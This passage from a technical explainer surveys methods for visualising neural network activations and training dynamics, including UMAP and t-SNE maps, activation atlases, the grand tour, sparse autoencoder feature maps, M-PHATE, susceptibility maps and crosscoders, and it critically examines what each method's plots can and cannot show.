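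The link between two points can have a different weight from each point, $u$ and $v$, and UMAP combines them as $u+v-uv$. For example, weights of 0.54 and 0.16 combine to 0.61. If only one point has the other among its neighbours, the link keeps the weight from that point.

The layout begins with a rough arrangement calculated from the whole graph. The program then pulls linked dots together in proportion to their weight. Every time it does so, it also pushes one of the two dots away from a few randomly chosen others. These steps approximately minimise

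$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[w_{ij}\log v_{ij}+(1-w_{ij})\log(1-v_{ij})\Big],\qquad v_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\,\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}}.$$

The first term is large if linked dots are far apart, and the second is large if unlinked dots are close together. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on a setting called *min-dist*, which controls how tightly dots may pack. McInnes and colleagues regard *min-dist* as essentially a matter of appearance.

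The number of neighbours, $k$, has more influence on what a reader sees. A small $k$ preserves fine detail but tends to break the data into many separate pieces, while a large $k$ captures broad structure but averages out the detail. McInnes and colleagues demonstrate the danger of a small $k$ with points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, which have no groups. UMAP's plot showed accidental gaps and clumps in the sample as if they were real structure.

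"UMAP: Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection for Dimension Reduction" claims that UMAP runs faster than t-SNE and "arguably" preserves more of the large-scale structure. It reports that, in practice, the time for the slowest step grows roughly as $N^{1.14}$ for $N$ points, so doubling the data makes that step take about 2.2 times as long. The starting arrangement may partly explain the better large-scale structure, since the version of t-SNE above starts from random positions. Either way, UMAP's cost function has no term that makes the distance between two remote groups match their distance in the full space.

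### Both maps for the same networks

Rauber and colleagues drew input maps and unit maps of networks that classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, and colour photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They used two designs, one with four fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and a convolutional one with 512 units in its last hidden layer. To make the input maps, they ran 2,000 test images through a network, applied t-SNE to the activation vectors of one layer, and coloured each image's dot by its true class.

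They scored the maps by *neighbourhood hit*, the average share of a dot's six nearest neighbours on the map that share its class. With ten classes of equal size, random placement would score about 10%.

| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 89.1% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer, fully connected, untrained | 83.8% |
| MNIST | The same layer after training | 98.4% |
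| SVHN | Last hidden layer, fully connected, untrained | 20.9% |
| SVHN | First hidden layer, fully connected, trained | 52.8% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, fully connected, trained | 67.0% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, convolutional, trained | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last hidden layer, convolutional, trained | 53.4% |

In the second row, the untrained network's map had clear groups of digits, though Rauber and colleagues had expected it to mix up the classes. MNIST images of the same digit are already similar as pixels, and random weights preserve much of that similarity. Groups in a map are therefore not evidence of learning unless they can be compared with a map from before training. The improvement after training is much stronger evidence on SVHN, where the untrained score was low.

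A low score is harder to interpret. The CIFAR-10 network classified about 79% of test images correctly, although only 53% of neighbours on its map shared a class. The output layer uses all 512 activations, so it can separate classes that overlap on the map. Rauber and colleagues say that clear separation implies an easy classification task, but poor separation doesn't necessarily imply a difficult one.

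Their maps also helped them find individual problem images. In a sample of 2,000 SVHN training images, the convolutional network misclassified only two, one of which had the wrong label.

The most useful discovery came from the SVHN maps, where nearly every digit formed two groups, one of dark digits on a light background and the other of light digits on a dark background. The classes don't depend on this difference, so Rauber and colleagues guessed that removing it would help. They converted the photographs to edge images, which are bright along a digit's outline in both cases, and retrained the networks.

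The double groups disappeared, and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one. This is better evidence than the map alone, because the map led to a prediction that could have failed. But the edge images also lack colour and gradual changes in brightness, so the contrast may not account for the whole gain.

### Groups of units

For the unit maps, Rauber and colleagues used the distance $1-|r|$. Because of the absolute value, a unit that turns on for a class appears next to a unit that turns off for it. They drew the maps with *multidimensional scaling*, which preserves all distances as accurately as possible, rather than t-SNE, because they wanted to see relationships between distant units as well as close ones.

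The unit map for MNIST had no clear pattern until its 512 units were coloured by how well each one distinguished eights from other digits. The units that did this best were scattered over the map before training but close together afterwards.

For SVHN, Rauber and colleagues coloured each unit by the class it distinguished best. The colours formed compact patches that divided almost the whole map among the ten digits, even though the units' positions didn't depend on the classes. They conclude that training produces groups of closely related units that work together.

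Some of this grouping is unavoidable. If two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with "this is an eight", the correlation between them is at least

$$0.9^2-(1-0.9^2)=0.62,$$

so they must end up fairly close together. With correlations of 0.6 the same formula gives −0.28, and the units could be unrelated. So for strongly specialised units, the patches mostly repeat the fact that the units are specialised. They also don't show that the units in a patch interact. The colours need some care too, because Rauber and colleagues scaled the scores within each class. A brightly coloured unit is good compared with other units, but may still be poor at recognising the class.

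Using the two maps together showed more precisely what unit 460 responded to. The unit was in the patch for the digit 3, so a reader with only the unit map would have called it a detector of threes. Rauber and colleagues coloured the input map by the unit's activation and found that it was high for only one of the two groups of threes, the one with light backgrounds. It was also high for a five that looked rather like a three and had a light background.

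They also tried to show how the input map changes from layer to layer. Separate t-SNE runs put the same group in different places, so they used the first layer's map as the starting position for every layer's map. They then joined each image's dots across layers into a trail. For MNIST, the groups stayed in place and became tighter in later layers, and few trails crossed from one group to another. The shared starting position must account for some of this stability, since t-SNE's objective does little to move a whole group from where it starts.

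### An atlas of average activations

A reader can see which image each dot on an input map came from, but not which aspect of the image the layer represents. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) replaced the dots with feature visualisations of activation vectors.

Carter and colleagues ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. They used UMAP to arrange the vectors, which can have 512 dimensions, on a page. They then laid a grid over the page, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated an image for each average. They also estimated which class each cell supports most.

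In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner. Fur appears below them, followed by legs and feet, then the ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. People and printed text have their own regions. In the atlas of a later layer, a single cell combines sand and water, which were separate in the earlier atlas.

An atlas can show combinations of units that nobody had thought to look for. Carter and colleagues compared the cells that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark" and noticed one that looked like a shark's teeth and pink gums but also supported "baseball". When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as a great white shark.

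Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 images for each pair of classes they examined. The patches produced the intended mistake in about two out of five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They had picked promising pairs, and they say many comparisons reveal nothing like this. Still, the patches show that some of the cells correspond to something the network uses.

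Averaging can produce misleading images. In the three-unit example, a cell containing states 2 and 3 would have the average (0.5, 0.5, 1), which the units never produce. An image generated from that average might look convincing but represent nothing that happens in the network. The same can happen in an atlas wherever UMAP puts different vectors in the same cell. A finer grid reduces the risk but leaves more images to look through. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the vectors with standard clustering methods instead and found the resulting images harder to interpret.

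Carter and colleagues list further limits. An atlas covers only the activations in the sample, though 100,000 were often enough. It also loses what they call the compositional structure of activations. A vector that combines "water" and "crane" gets one position on the page, so the reader can't see that it shares parts with two other regions. Atlases of different layers don't line up, and comparing atlases of two slightly different networks is nearly useless.

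### A tour through flat views

The *grand tour*, a method from the 1980s, slowly rotates the points in the full space and shows the flat shadow they cast at each moment, so nobody has to choose a single view. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) applied it to neural networks. In the three-unit example, a viewer would see the square turn into a triangle with a dot in the middle and back again, and could work out that the four points form a tetrahedron.

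Each view is a linear projection. If an activation vector has $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, its position on the screen is

$$p=x_1v_1+x_2v_2+\dots+x_nv_n,$$

where $v_k$ is the point on the screen where the axis of unit $k$ ends. The trajectory diagram of 1989 used the same formula with weights in place of activations and with fixed spokes. In the grand tour the spokes move, and the viewer can also drag them by hand.

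This is most useful for the output layer, because each unit stands for a class and the outputs add up to 1. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger trained a network to recognise ten kinds of clothing and dragged the spokes for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots to the corners of a triangle. An image rated half sandal and half sneaker lands halfway along one side, and one rated a third of each class lands in the centre. Most of the uncertain images were near the sides, so their output was usually split between two kinds of shoe. With pullovers, coats and shirts, the images filled the whole triangle, and the network often confused all three.

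In the t-SNE and UMAP maps, these two kinds of confusion were hard or impossible to tell apart. The linear view is also ambiguous if the spokes of the other seven classes have zero length and the triangle is centred on the origin, because an image that the network confidently classifies as a bag then also appears in the middle. Colouring the dots by class or moving the spoke for bags resolves this.

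Li, Zhao and Scheidegger argue for linear views mainly because a change in the picture should match the change in the data. When their digit classifier suddenly learned to recognise ones, all the digits moved in the t-SNE and UMAP maps, so the change was hard to spot. In a fixed linear view, each dot's position depends only on its own activations, so only the dots for ones would have jumped.

The method can also align two layers. Any weight matrix is equivalent to a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation. A grand tour already rotates the data, so Li, Zhao and Scheidegger leave out the rotations and animate only the stretching. Without this adjustment, a layer that reversed the sign of every activation would make all the dots move through the centre of the screen, even though their arrangement had not changed in any important way. The ReLU between layers is not linear,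 so the animation still has to show it separately.

The grand tour becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. On average, a random two-dimensional view of $n$ dimensions keeps $2/n$ of the variance. That is 20% for ten output units, but only 0.4% for a hidden layer of 512, where most views would show a shapeless cloud. The neighbour embeddings t-SNE and UMAP are much better for finding groups. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger suggest using a neighbour embedding to reduce a layer to a moderate number of dimensions, then viewing the result with the grand tour.

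### When units are the wrong things to plot

A unit map is based on the assumption that each unit is a sensible object to draw, which is false if features are spread over many units. Carter and colleagues compare units to letters of the alphabet, which are much less informative about English than the words they form.

Here is a small case of superposition, in which two units carry three features. Suppose exactly one feature is present at a time, each equally often, and produces these activations:

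| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The two units are uncorrelated, so a unit map would have two unrelated dots. An input map would have three groups, one for each feature. The features are directions 120° apart, and neither unit corresponds to any of them.

When several features can be present together, as in a real network, an input map no longer has one group per feature. Twenty features that are independently present or absent can form over a million combinations. Plotting the features themselves would be simpler, but that requires finding them first.

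A *sparse dictionary* is a list of directions $d_1,d_2,\dots$ in activation space, chosen so that a few of them are enough to rebuild any activation vector $h$:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k f_k\,d_k,\qquad f_k\geq0,$$

with most of the strengths $f_k$ equal to zero. The usual way to find one is to train a small extra network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on a large collection of activation vectors. Its hidden units calculate the strengths, and its output weights are the directions. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the strengths, such as

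$$\Big\|h-b-\sum_k f_kd_k\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k,$$

where every direction has length 1, and $\lambda$ determines how much the penalty counts.

A dictionary can make the hidden rule in the three-unit example visible. It could use units a, b and c as its three directions. Each is on half of the time, so the strengths add up to 1.5 on average. It could instead set $b$ to the average state and use four directions, one from that average to each state. Exactly one direction is then active at a time, with a strength of 0.87. Both options rebuild the states perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training would favour it if the dictionary had room for four directions.

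No two of the four features are ever active together, and each pair has a correlation of −1/3. Comparing pairs of features therefore reveals the dependence that comparing pairs of units missed. However, there are now four objects to show instead of three, and they are again equally far apart, so a flat map still can't keep all their distances.

Real dictionaries increase the number of objects much more. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a layer of 512 units in a small language model, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, used dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for one layer of a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token, so a list of the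 active features is fairly short. But a map of the largest dictionary, at one pixel per feature, would fill four of the screens from the first section. About 65% of that dictionary's features never became active in a large sample of text, so their pixels would show nothing useful.

Templeton and colleagues therefore drew maps of small neighbourhoods. They chose a feature, found the others whose directions had the smallest angles to it, and arranged them with UMAP. Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, which are also in California but further from the city, were further away. A map of units could have shown this only if the model had single units for these places.

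The number of dots on such a map depends on the size of the dictionary, just as the number of cells in an atlas depends on the grid. In the smallest dictionary of the 2023 study, a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, three did, and each responded most strongly to a different kind of base64 text. Neither count is the true number of base64 features in the model. A dense cluster on a feature map may therefore mean that the dictionary has split one thing into many features.

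A feature map could also mislead readers about the ten features for position in the line that Gurnee and colleagues described in their character-count work, published in 2026. The map would show the features as ten dots, which a reader might take for ten separate concepts instead of pieces of one continuous curve.

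## Following many units together through training

Each map in the previous section shows a single checkpoint. One way to show training is to draw a map for every checkpoint and play them in order, but the dots can then jump across the map even when the network hardly changes.

### Why separate maps don't line up

The loss functions that t-SNE and UMAP minimise depend only on the distances between dots, so rotating or mirroring a map doesn't change the loss. The relative positions of distant groups also barely affect it. Two runs on the same activations may therefore put the sevens at the top left of one map and the bottom right of the other. Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), in *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, point out that a non-linear projection doesn't turn the axes of the original space into straight lines, so a direction on one map has no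 counterpart on another.

Separate PCA plots have a milder version of this problem. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so a plot can flip from left to right between checkpoints. The top two directions can also swap places. If they account for 31% and 30% of the variance at one checkpoint, and 30% and 31% at the next, the whole cloud seems to turn over although almost nothing has moved.

The simplest remedy is a *shared projection*, which runs PCA once on the activation vectors from all checkpoints and uses the same two directions for every frame, so a dot moves only if its activations change. But information can shift during training to directions outside the fixed view. For example, if two groups of inputs differ by 1 in unit 1 early in training and by 1 in unit 2 later, a fixed view along unit 1 shows them merging, even though the layer separates them as well as before.

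Another remedy is to *align* the maps while drawing them. Rauber and colleagues gave all their maps the same starting positions, which encourages alignment but doesn't enforce it. Dynamic t-SNE goes further and adds a penalty when a dot moves far between successive maps. Cantareira and colleagues use an aligned version of UMAP, which minimises the following cost for each checkpoint $k$:

$$C_k=(1-\lambda)\,C_k^{\text{UMAP}}+\lambda\gamma\,\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|P_i^{(k)}-\bar P_i\big\|.$$

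Here $P_i^{(k)}$ is the position of dot $i$ on map $k$, and $\bar P_i$ is its average position over all the maps. The program sets $\gamma$ automatically, and the user sets $\lambda$, which was 0.1 in the paper's experiments. A larger $\lambda$ gives steadier maps that fit the individual checkpoints less well.

The penalty also shrinks real movements. If an input's activations change once, halfway through training, its dot might belong at 0 on the first five of ten maps and at 10 on the last five. The penalty pulls all ten dots towards their average position, 5. Dots that stay in place on aligned maps are therefore weak evidence that the network was stable, while a dot that moves a long way despite the penalty is better evidence of change.

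Cantareira and colleagues join each input's dots into a trail and fit a smooth field of arrows to all the trails. The arrows show the general flow without thousands of crossing lines, but an input that moves against the flow has little effect on them.

### One map for all epochs

Gigante and colleagues avoid the alignment problem by drawing a single map of the whole run. Their method, *M-PHATE*, plots a dot for every hidden unit at every epoch. Their main example is the MNIST network with three layers of 64 units from the first section. Over 300 epochs, its 192 units produce 57,600 dots.

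**The trace.** At each epoch $\tau$, the method records the activation $F_i^{(\tau)}(Y_k)$ of every unit $i$ on the same set of inputs $Y_k$. It then z-scores each unit at each epoch, as described in the first section, to give the trace $T(\tau,i,k)$. Without this step, the map would mostly show the biases, which add a constant to each unit's activations and cause most of the variation in the raw numbers. Each unit at each epoch is a point $T(\tau,i)$ with one coordinate per input. Because the inputs are fixed, the coordinates mean the same thing at every epoch.

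**Links within an epoch.** Two units $i$ and $j$ at the same epoch get a link of strength

$$K^{(\tau)}(i,j)=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\|T(\tau,i)-T(\tau,j)\|}{\sigma_{\tau,i}}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

where $\sigma_{\tau,i}$ is the distance from unit $i$ to its second-nearest neighbour at that epoch. Gigante and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5, which gives the link a sharp cut-off. Its strength is 0.97 at half of $\sigma$, 0.37 at $\sigma$ and 0.0005 at one and a half times $\sigma$. So every unit has a few close neighbours, however spread out the units are.

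**Links between epochs.** A unit also has links to itself at other epochs:

$$K^{(i)}(\tau,\upsilon)=\exp\!\left[-\frac{\|T(\tau,i)-T(\upsilon,i)\|^2}{\epsilon^2}\right].$$

The width $\epsilon$, which is the same for all units and epochs, is the average distance from a unit to the 25th most similar version of itself. Because the width is fixed, these links do depend on how fast a unit changes. A change of $\epsilon/2$ gives a link of 0.78, and a change of $2\epsilon$ gives a link of 0.02.

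All other pairs get a strength of zero. A point can link to 191 other units and 299 other versions of itself, which is less than 1% of the other points on the map.

**Diffusion.** The next step averages the strengths in the two directions of each link, then divides each row of the table by its sum. The resulting table $P$ gives the probabilities of a random walk from point to point. Two different units at different epochs have no direct link, but the walk can get from one to the other in two steps. It can change epoch and then unit, or unit and then epoch:

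$$P^2\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,j)\big)=P\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,i)\big)\,P\big((\upsilon,i),(\upsilon,j)\big)+P\big((\tau,i),(\tau,j)\big)\,P\big((\tau,j),(\upsilon,j)\big).$$

Longer walks can take many more routes, so the result depends less on any single link. The program sets the number of steps $t$ automatically.

**Layout.** The general method PHATE, on which M-PHATE builds, measures how different the destinations of two walks are:

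$$\Phi_t(a,b)=\big\|\log P^t(a)-\log P^t(b)\big\|,$$

where $P^t(a)$ lists the probabilities of reaching every point from $a$ in $t$ steps. Because of the logarithm, a difference between 0.4 and 0.2 counts no more than one between 0.0004 and 0.0002, so unlikely, remote destinations also influence the distance. Multidimensional scaling then turns these distances into positions on the page.

On the MNIST map, the dots spread out in order of epoch. The units move a long way between early epochs and in smaller steps as training converges. In later epochs, units that respond most to the same digit gather together, often from different layers. The shrinking steps are better evidence about the network than the order of the epochs, which comes partly from the method because it links each unit across epochs only to itself.

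### How many neighbours survive

To compare M-PHATE with other projections, Gigante and colleagues counted how many of a dot's ten nearest neighbours in the full space were still among its ten nearest on the map. They made one count among the other units at the same epoch and another across the same unit at other epochs. They also measured the correlation between how fast the units moved on the map and how fast the validation loss changed.

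| Map | Same-epoch neighbours kept | Same-unit neighbours kept | Correlation with change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 26% | 95% | 0.81 |
| t-SNE with M-PHATE's links | 13% | 91% | 0.33 |
| Ordinary PHATE | 5% | 47% | 0.25 |
| Ordinary t-SNE | 6% | 96% | −0.04 |

Random placement would keep about 10/191, or 5%, of the same-epoch neighbours and 3% of the same-unit ones. Ordinary t-SNE therefore shows each unit's history very well but shows almost nothing about which units were similar at a given epoch. This is expected, because a unit's nearest neighbours among all 57,600 points are often earlier and later versions of itself, and t-SNE mainly preserves nearest neighbours.

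M-PHATE preserves neighbours within an epoch five times better than chance, but it still loses about three quarters of them. Two dots side by side on the map may belong to units with quite different responses, so judging whether a particular pair is similar requires checking their activations.

### Maps of forgetting

A network that learns several tasks one after another often forgets the earlier ones. Gigante and colleagues split MNIST into five tasks of two digits each and trained networks with two layers of 400 units for four epochs per task, taking a snapshot every 50 batches. They used three setups. In *task* learning, each task had its own output units. In *domain* learning, all tasks shared the same two outputs. *Class* learning, the hardest, used ten outputs, one per digit.

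They compared two optimisers, Adagrad and Adam, with *rehearsal*, which used Adam but filled half of every batch with examples from earlier tasks. The maps for plain Adam often showed a collapse when the task changed, with many units moving quickly into a new arrangement. The collapse was weaker in the second layer. Second-layer units changed mainly in the first two or three of the 16 snapshots of a new task, while first-layer units kept changing throughout.

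To measure this, Gigante and colleagues grouped the dots into clusters before and after each change of task. They compared the two groupings using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The table gives the final validation loss over all tasks, followed by this index.

| Setting | Rehearsal | Adagrad | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.047; 0.741 | 0.104; 0.772 | 0.042; 0.716 |
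| Domain | 0.709; 0.719 | 0.462; 0.768 | 1.062; 0.740 |
| Class | 2.904; 0.614 | 1.884; 0.632 | 4.156; 0.466 |

Networks with more stable groups had lower losses, with a reported correlation of −0.94. Nearly all of this correlation comes from class learning. Without the bottom row, it is only −0.12, and in task learning the most stable groups occur with the highest loss. The experiment supports a link between collapse and forgetting when forgetting is severe, but the index doesn't reliably rank methods in the easier settings.

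### Spread and memorisation

In another experiment, Gigante and colleagues trained eight networks with three layers of 128 units. Some had safeguards against memorisation, including penalties on large weights and *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units at each update. Two others could only memorise, because their training images had random labels or consisted of random pixels. The *memorisation error* is the gap between validation loss and training loss.

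They measured how far the dots at each epoch spread out on the map and added up the variances. They first recorded the activations using validation images, then repeated the experiment with training images to see whether a map could detect memorisation without validation data.

| Network | Memorisation error | Spread, validation images | Spread, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.09 | 382 | 59 |
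| Penalty on absolute weights | 0.02 | 141 | 77 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 0.03 | 50 | 35 |
| Random labels | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Random pixels | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The errors are from the experiment with validation images. The rank correlation between error and spread was −0.98 there and −0.95 in the repeat.

Gigante and colleagues suggest that memorising units respond to tiny details that most images lack. These units hardly respond to most images, so their profiles are similar and their dots stay close together. With dropout, units receive different corrections and their dots move apart.

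The ranking is impressive, though it rests on only eight networks, at least two of which could only memorise. The spread itself is much less stable than the ranking. For dropout it fell from 382 to 59 in the repeat, so no fixed value separates good networks from bad ones, and a single network's spread reveals little without other networks to compare it with.

### Placing tokens by how the heads respond

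In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) follow a small transformer through training. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, but no ordinary hidden units. Here each dot stands for a token in a particular context, so the same word can have many dots. A dot's 16 coordinates are its *susceptibilities*, one for each attention head.

A susceptibility measures what happens to one token's loss when small random changes to a head's weights affect the loss in general. If $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $L(w)$ the average loss over all text, and $\ell_{xy}(w)$ the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, then the susceptibility of head $C$ is

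$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big],\qquad \phi_C(w)=L(w)-L(w^*),$$

where $\phi_C$ allows only the weights of head $C$ to change. The random changes come from a noisy walk around the checkpoint, which favours weights with a low loss.

Here is a simplified example with four random changes to one head and two tokens, A and B:

| Change | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss on A | Rise in loss on B |
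|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.20 |

The loss on A rises three times as fast as the average. Subtracting the average leaves 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the susceptibility is −0.025. For B the same calculation gives +0.006. (The exact definition takes one of the averages in the covariance over changes to all the weights, which this example ignores.)

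Wang and colleagues say that a head *expresses* a token if the susceptibility is negative and *suppresses* it if the susceptibility is positive. "Suppresses" can be too strong, because a positive value may only mean that the head helps predict this token less than it helps predict most others. For example, damaging the head also makes B harder to predict, but by less than it does for the average token.

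These coordinates help in comparing training runs. Different heads may play the same role in two runs, but this only reorders the 16 coordinates, so the maps can still look alike.

### From a thin band to coloured stripes

Wang and colleagues calculated the 16 susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens, z-scored each head's values, and arranged the tokens with UMAP. They coloured the dots by eight patterns, such as numbers, spaces, and the beginnings and ends of words. They showed the maps at four checkpoints from a run of about 50,000 steps. Each map has a common direction marked on it, so readers can compare colours and shapes without following individual dots.

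| Step | Appearance of the map |
|---|---|
| 900 | A thin band with the colours mixed |
| 9,000 | Colours still largely mixed, but a group of spacing tokens has split off |
| 17,500 | A thicker band with coloured stripes; the spacing group has rejoined it at one end |
| 49,900 | Clear stripes; the spacing group now joins the band in two places, like a fin |

The band is long and thin because a token's susceptibilities mostly rise and fall together across all heads. The first principal component is close to their average, and it accounts for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. The share left for differences between heads therefore quadruples, from 1.2% to 4.8%. Most of the interesting changes on the map come from these differences.

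The thickening reflects a known mechanism. An *induction* pattern is a pair of tokens that recurs in the same text, such as "the cat … the cat". After the second "the", the model can use the earlier pair to predict "cat". Two heads in the first layer of this model pass on information about the previous token, and two heads in the second layer use it to find the earlier pair. Earlier studies of the same model had found that these heads formed during two successive stages of training, which ended at about steps 9,000 and 17,500.

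On the map, induction tokens move to one side of the band and word endings to the other. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. The change also appears in plots of the average susceptibilities, where the values for induction tokens rise slowly from about step 2,000 and quickly from shortly before step 10,000. Those plots don't use UMAP, so it can't have produced the change.

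The fin, which was new, consists of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, that follow other spacing tokens. The further out a token is, the more spacing tokens come before it on average, and some near the rim follow hundreds of spaces. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has some mechanism for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they haven't found it. A space becomes easier to predict as a run of spaces gets longer, so the fin might partly reflect how predictable the tokens are. The model's tokeniser also matters, because it often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

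The researchers trained the same model three more times, with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The finished maps had similar stripes and a fin, even though different heads handled induction. How the maps developed varied more. The spacing tokens split off from the band in the first two runs, but not in the third or fourth.

### Checking the map against UMAP's settings

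Because UMAP can create false groups, Wang and colleagues redrew their maps with between 15 and the equivalent of 8,000 neighbours per point and ignored anything that did not appear in every map. Changing how tightly the points could pack together made little difference. The spacing tokens at step 9,000 formed a separate group with both 45 and 125 neighbours.

In a plot of the first three principal components, the overall order of the patterns and the separation of induction tokens were still visible, but the fin was not. Its tokens formed a dense clump in the middle of other tokens. The information that separates them from the others must be mainly in the fourth and later components, each of which accounts for at most 0.33% of the variance.

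A structure that accounts for so little variance can still matter to the model. But random error in the susceptibilities could noticeably affect coordinates this small, and changing UMAP's settings doesn't test for that. The best support for the fin is a plot of average susceptibilities against the number of preceding spaces, which shows a steady change without any projection.

### Larger models

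Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, the smallest of the open Pythia language models they study. Their map of 780,000 tokens in context shows only the finished model, and they describe UMAP as "purely illustrative".

Instead of picking out groups by eye, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours in the full space and searched for groups with low *conductance*:

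$$\text{conductance}(S)=\frac{\text{total strength of links leaving }S}{\text{total strength of all links from }S}.$$

A value near 0 means the group's members link almost entirely to one another. A random group has a value near 1 because nearly all its links lead outside the group. Before building the links, the researchers removed the part of the susceptibilities that all heads share. That shared part had made the earlier maps thin.

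This produced 510 groups, many of which separate different uses of the same symbol. For example, an asterisk for multiplication is in a different group from one that marks italics. About half (259) matched a feature from sparse dictionaries for the larger Pythia-70M. The others aren't necessarily spurious, because several features can describe one token, but this method puts each token in at most one group.

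Gordon and colleagues then measured the conductance of the same groups of tokens in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It stayed well below 1, so the groups aren't unique to the small model. But when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 groups, possibly because susceptibilities are harder to estimate when there are more weights to perturb.

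Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a problem of this kind in Pythia-1B while estimating a related measure of how tightly the training data constrain a component's weights. The usual random walk moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer described the area around the checkpoint. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the walk gave almost no information about the loss.

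They therefore restricted the changes to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same, and measured all 144 heads and hidden-unit blocks at all 154 public checkpoints. For comparison, they removed each component and recorded the effect on a task with nested brackets. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the curvature of the loss had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in this effect, but much of the correlation came from a trend that all components shared. Their result means that anyone drawing susceptibility maps of large models should check how far the random changes move the predictions. It doesn't show that the maps by Gordon and colleagues are wrong, since those use different settings and a different measure.

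### One dictionary for many checkpoints

If researchers train a separate sparse dictionary at each checkpoint, feature 7 in one does not correspond to feature 7 in the next. A *crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints together, solves this problem.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, the crosscoder combines the activation vectors $a^\theta$ from all checkpoints $\theta$ into a single list of feature strengths $f$. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's vector from that list:

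$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}a^\theta+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^\theta=b^\theta+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^\theta.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak strengths to zero. The strength $f_i$ is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction $d_i^\theta$ for the feature. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vectors and large values of $f_i\|d_i^\theta\|$.

As a result, the length of $d_i^\theta$ shows how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint. Suppose a feature for plural nouns exists only late in training. The feature's strength for the word "teachers" is still high at every checkpoint, because the list of strengths is shared. At the early checkpoints, the crosscoder can keep the feature out of the rebuilt vector only by making its direction very short. Plotting the direction's length against training steps therefore shows the feature's rise and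 fall.

Ge and colleagues tested this reading by training linear classifiers to tell from a checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifier's error tended to be smaller when the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two.

The method needs a lot of memory. For Pythia-160M, the largest dictionary has 98,304 features, and each has 768 input weights and 768 output weights at each of the 32 checkpoints. That comes to about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model has.

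### When features appear

Ge and colleagues plotted the curves of 50 randomly chosen features from each model, scaled so that every curve peaks at 1. This makes the timing easy to compare but hides how strong each feature was. Most curves had one of two shapes. Some features existed from the start, when the weights were still random. Their curves dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly declined. Other features began to form at about step 1,000 and peaked at various times afterwards.

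Before step 1,000, the loss fell quickly even though few new features formed. Ge and colleagues found that the model was mainly learning how often each token and each pair of tokens occurs. Wang and colleagues studied a small transformer that also began by learning common pairs.

Most of the features that formed later also lasted, with directions longer than 0.3 at over 60% of the checkpoints. The share of checkpoints can differ greatly from the share of training, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints are from before step 10,000 in a run of 143,000 steps. A feature that appeared at step 10,000 and stayed until the end would exist for 93% of training but at only 12 checkpoints, or 38%. One that appeared at step 1,000 and stayed would be present at 66% of the checkpoints.

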